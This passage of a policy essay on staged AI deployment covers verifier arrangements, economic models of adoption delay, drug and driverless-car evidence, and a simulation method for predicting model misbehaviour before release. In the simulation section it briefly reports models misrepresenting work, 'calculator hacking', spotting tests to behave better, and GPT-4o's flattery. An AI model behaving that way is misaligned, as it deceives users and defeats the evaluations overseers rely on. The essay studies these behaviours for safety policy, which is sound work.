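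Private verification organisations could supply some of the missing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* that a competitive market of verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. Because developers would hire the verifiers, they might choose the most lenient one. The July bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it approved proves unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which weakens their financial incentive to be careful.

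The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers and a private assessment industry would have to start almost from nothing. But the government would have to hire people whom those developers can pay far more. In a mixed arrangement, private verifiers could read most of the records while government staff choose the sample, repeat some checks and make the decision. The July bill would allow part of this by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment to test a verifier's findings.

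Whichever arrangement Congress chooses, it could limit the number of models in each stage to what the regulator can review. Developers would then have a reason to support a larger budget for the regulator, but a queue could also lead them to press for faster, less careful decisions.

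## The cost of delay and the alternatives to staging

While a system is in a limited stage, most of the people it could help cannot use it. Economists have modelled when this delay is worthwhile. Their answers differ, mainly because they assume different things about how people discover harm and whether they can undo it.

### The case for adopting slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have harmful uses (a "disaster" in the model). If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students' education.

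Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to happen. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come is about 8%, and after 40 years about 3%. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the sectors with the least to lose should switch first.

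The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector when the new one improves by 2.6%, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. When the possible damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

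Companies adopt a new technology faster than is best for society because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also start with the wrong sectors, since a social media platform could profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. A date is enough in their model because evidence about the dangers arrives over time, whether or not the technology is in use.

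### When use teaches more than waiting

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions that assumption, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with "learning by doing", in which harm becomes visible only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

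Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Let *m* be the chance that it is harmful. A regulator who could learn nothing should allow it only if *m* is below 25%. But full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and the regulator could then stop it. If later benefits count as much as earlier ones, the expected value of trying is:

(1 − 4*m*) + (1 − *m*) = 2 − 5*m*

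This is positive when *m* is below 40%, so the information can justify an expected loss in the first period.

The best first step is smaller if early users cannot go back. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, the regulator should allow use everywhere if adoption is reversible, but in only two-thirds of the economy if it is not. If the chance of harm is 27%, the regulator should refuse if it can learn nothing from early use, but otherwise start with about 45% of the economy, even if adoption is irreversible.

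The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best starting level.

| | Harm shows only in use | Harm shows with time, even without use |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Start faster | No change |
| Irreversible, and the regulator expects a net benefit | Start more slowly | Start more slowly |
| Irreversible, and the regulator expects a net loss | Start faster, unless harm is too likely | No change |

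Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might provide more information than they assume, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. This approach would be close to staged deployment.

Gans's model probably understates how much a small stage can reveal. It assumes that a tenth of the use gives a tenth of the chance of discovery, which is roughly right only for very rare failures. If a full release would produce 10 million uses and a failure happens once in 100,000 uses, a stage with 1 million uses is almost certain to include that failure. Releasing to everyone would expose ten times as many people while barely raising the chance of seeing it.

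In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) argued for making AI adoption easier to reverse, which would lower the cost of learning from use.

### Combining approval with later controls

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a company that can pay to test a product before launch and continues to receive evidence afterwards. An unregulated company earns the same amount whether the product is good or harmful, so it launches at once and never withdraws the product.

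A government can make the company pay for harm, order it to withdraw the product, or require approval before launch. The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of it, liability for the full damage is enough, because the company then gains and loses exactly what society does. If others receive much of the benefit, as with a vaccine that slows an epidemic, full liability makes the company give up on testing too soon. Henry and colleagues recommend dropping liability and using fairly lenient standards for approval and withdrawal when that outside benefit is very large, and stricter standards with some liability when it is smaller.

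Withdrawal stops the harm in Henry and colleagues' model, but some sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's model cannot stop it. Henry and colleagues' assumption fits an AI model that the developer hosts, while Acemoglu and Lensman's fits one with open weights. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a case in between, where information arrives only after launch and undoing the decision is costly. It identifies conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reconsider. Repeated gates rule out such a promise, so they probably suit systems that a company can restrict at low cost.

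### What delay has cost

Drug approval provides some of the best evidence on the harm caused by delay. From 1992, US drug companies paid fees to the FDA, which in return had to meet deadlines for its reviews. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the new system.

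In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimate that faster access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the faster reviews caused every safety withdrawal and the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. However, they calculated the years gained from estimates of economic value, not from counts of patients who lived longer. Their upper limit on the losses also counts only drugs withdrawn from the market, although the FDA more often responds to a safety problem with a warning. The comparison is good evidence that months of delay can lead to deaths, but weaker evidence of the number.

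An older forecast about driverless cars produced even larger numbers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's simulation of 500 possible futures. In one, cars that were 10% safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020 and had saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which saved 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures.

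The simulation assumed that cars would improve faster if many people used them. But Waymo achieved its low crash rate while its cars were still limited to a few cities, which suggests that cars can improve a great deal even in a limited fleet. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the best policy lay somewhere between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her husband co-founded a driverless vehicle company, and said that he and his employers had no influence on the work.

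A delay of 20 years is very different from a stage of a few weeks, but even a short stage needs a substantial benefit to justify it. Let *c* be the chance that a system has a serious fault, *s* the share of such faults the stage catches, and *H* the harm that catching one prevents. If the system would bring a benefit of *B* per day at full use, and the stage gives a share *f* of users access for *T* days, the stage is worthwhile when:

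*c* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *B* × *T*

Suppose 1% of users have access for 30 days, the chance of a serious fault is 5%, and the stage catches half of such faults. To justify the delay, the harm prevented by catching a fault must be worth at least 1,188 days of the system's benefits, more than three years. A fault that merely annoys people will rarely do that much harm, but one that could shut down hospitals might. The benefits must be measured against what people already have. If they can keep using last year's model, they lose only the improvement while they wait.

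### Fairness, competition and false assurance

Those who get access first can gain an advantage. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview included several of the world's largest technology companies, while a small business with equally vulnerable software had to wait. Choosing some customers by lottery would be fairer and make the early users more representative. If the aim is to protect critical software, though, some inequality is deliberate. Unequal access can still help outsiders, since a bank that finds a flaw in open-source code can share the fix with everyone who uses that code.

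A mandate could also favour large developers. The example rule for an office agent requires the same hours of checking whether the developer earns $1 million a year or $10 billion. A small company may also need months to reach the required amount of use. Exempting less capable systems and charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce this advantage, but a large company could still wait more easily for its income.

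A harder objection is that staging would help foreign rivals. A country can apply the same rule to every company that sells there, as it does with cars and medicines, so its own developers need not be at a disadvantage at home. Abroad, a rival six months behind could close much of the gap during a four-month staging process. The developer could limit the loss by continuing to improve its models and selling to the customers in each stage. But a domestic staging rule can't stop people from downloading a foreign model with open weights, so the objection is largely correct for such models.

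A first stage that passes without incident can make people careless, as some of the experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues warned. One remedy is to publish the stage's limits along with its results. For example, a report of no failures in 50,000 tasks should add that the true rate could still be about 1 in 17,000 and that no attackers took part. A hospital that reads this has less reason to drop its own checks than one told only that the system was approved.

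### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Some faults can come to light before anyone outside the company uses the model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method intended to complement its other safety checks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

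1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply, which the user never sees.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An AI grader checks every reply for each known kind. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast for the new model.
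5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with what happened.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covered some of the same kinds. For those, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

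Assuming that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. It did better where the rate had changed substantially, which is what matters most at a gate, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such cases.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. A limited stage of 100,000 real replies could have exposed this error, because OpenAI would have expected about two cases and found about 35.

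The GPT-5.6 system card gives a median error of 1.2 times for disallowed content, such as sexual material, and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting completed work. These figures compare a simulation of GPT-5.5 with its real conversations, so they measure how realistic the simulation was, not how well it predicted GPT-5.6's behaviour. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method since making them. A law that relied on such forecasts would need to require developers to keep each method long enough to check its forecasts.

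Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests from records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

#### What the simulation cannot cover

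Simulations based on past conversations rarely test uses that only a new model makes possible. If a new model is the first that can run a company's payroll, few past users will have asked for that. A simulation of 1 million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, as will a small stage.

Long agent tasks are difficult to replay because each step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could also cause the harm that a simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code, past responses and read-only access to online services. A third model then tried to tell the real work from the simulated work. It mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected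 from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of these resources. For GPT-5.6, the figure was 42%.

These tests used coding tasks from OpenAI staff. An agent that negotiates with strangers would be harder to simulate because people's reactions are less predictable than a program's.

Outsiders can make a similar but less accurate forecast using public data. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. A regulator could therefore make its own forecast without private logs if the developer gave it access to the unreleased model. It could require this before the first stage, then use that stage to check the forecast and look for new uses.

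### Incident reports, recalls and liability

Incident reporting is among the eight priority measures that Uuk and colleagues drew from their survey, but staged deployment is not. Unlike staging, reporting keeps working after general release, when slow harms have had time to appear, but it does not limit how many people a fault can reach before the first report. The two measures complement each other because decisions to move to the next stage depend on incident reports, and staging keeps the number of victims small while investigators read them.

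The power to order a recall is a closer substitute for staging. If a developer hosts its model, notices a fault within a day and can repair the damage, a quick rollback may protect people almost as well as a limited stage, without making anyone wait. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order. Recall works poorly when the harm is slow to appear, as with Vioxx, or permanent, as with a leak of medical records.

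Liability can give companies a reason to be careful without requiring official approval. But a company pays only for harm that victims can trace to it. If victims can trace one harm in ten, the company expects to pay a tenth of the damage, and courts would have to award ten times each traced loss to restore the full incentive. A company also can't pay in full for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

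Lawmakers would have to decide whether passing a gate protects a developer from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues recount that the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval shielded the maker of a medical device, but in 2009 that it did not shield a drug company. Exempting companies from liability could encourage useful products. In a working paper on drug regulation, Philipson estimated that ending liability for activities the FDA already regulates well could benefit consumers by $48 billion to $755 billion a year, but that range is too wide to be much of a guide for AI. A short stage reveals little about rare or delayed harms, so passing one would be a weak reason to excuse a developer from paying for them.

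### When companies would wait anyway

The last premise of the argument for a mandate is that a legal duty works more reliably than voluntary staging. Suppose a limited stage would prevent an expected $100 million of harm but cost the developer $20 million in profit and its customers $10 million in lost benefits. Society would gain $70 million. A developer that would bear 30% of the harm, through lost customers and lawsuits, would avoid $30 million in losses by staging. That exceeds the $20 million in lost profit, so it will stage voluntarily. A developer that would bear only 10% would avoid just $10 million, so it will launch at once.

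Competition can change the first developer's decision. If a rival is ready to launch and would take another $40 million of the developer's profit, the total cost of waiting rises to $60 million. A law that makes both companies wait removes most of this extra cost, so each might support a shared duty that it would not accept alone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to reduce AI's risks as much as society would want.

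Companies have the strongest reason to stage a release when a fault would quickly hurt their own customers, who would know whom to blame. Most faults in ordinary software are like this, which helps explain why CrowdStrike added stages so soon after its outage. The incentive is weaker when the victims aren't customers, such as people who receive a criminal's AI-written emails, or when the harm takes years to appear. Companies can even have an incentive to keep a fault if customers enjoy it, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery.

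Requiring a limited release before a full one adds little where companies already do this, as OpenAI had with the GPT-4o update. The law can add more by letting someone outside the company decide whether deployment continues or expands. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in California only when the DMV suspended its permits. But official control does not guarantee that safety concerns will prevent an expansion, since the state's other regulator had earlier let Cruise expand despite the fire department's warnings.
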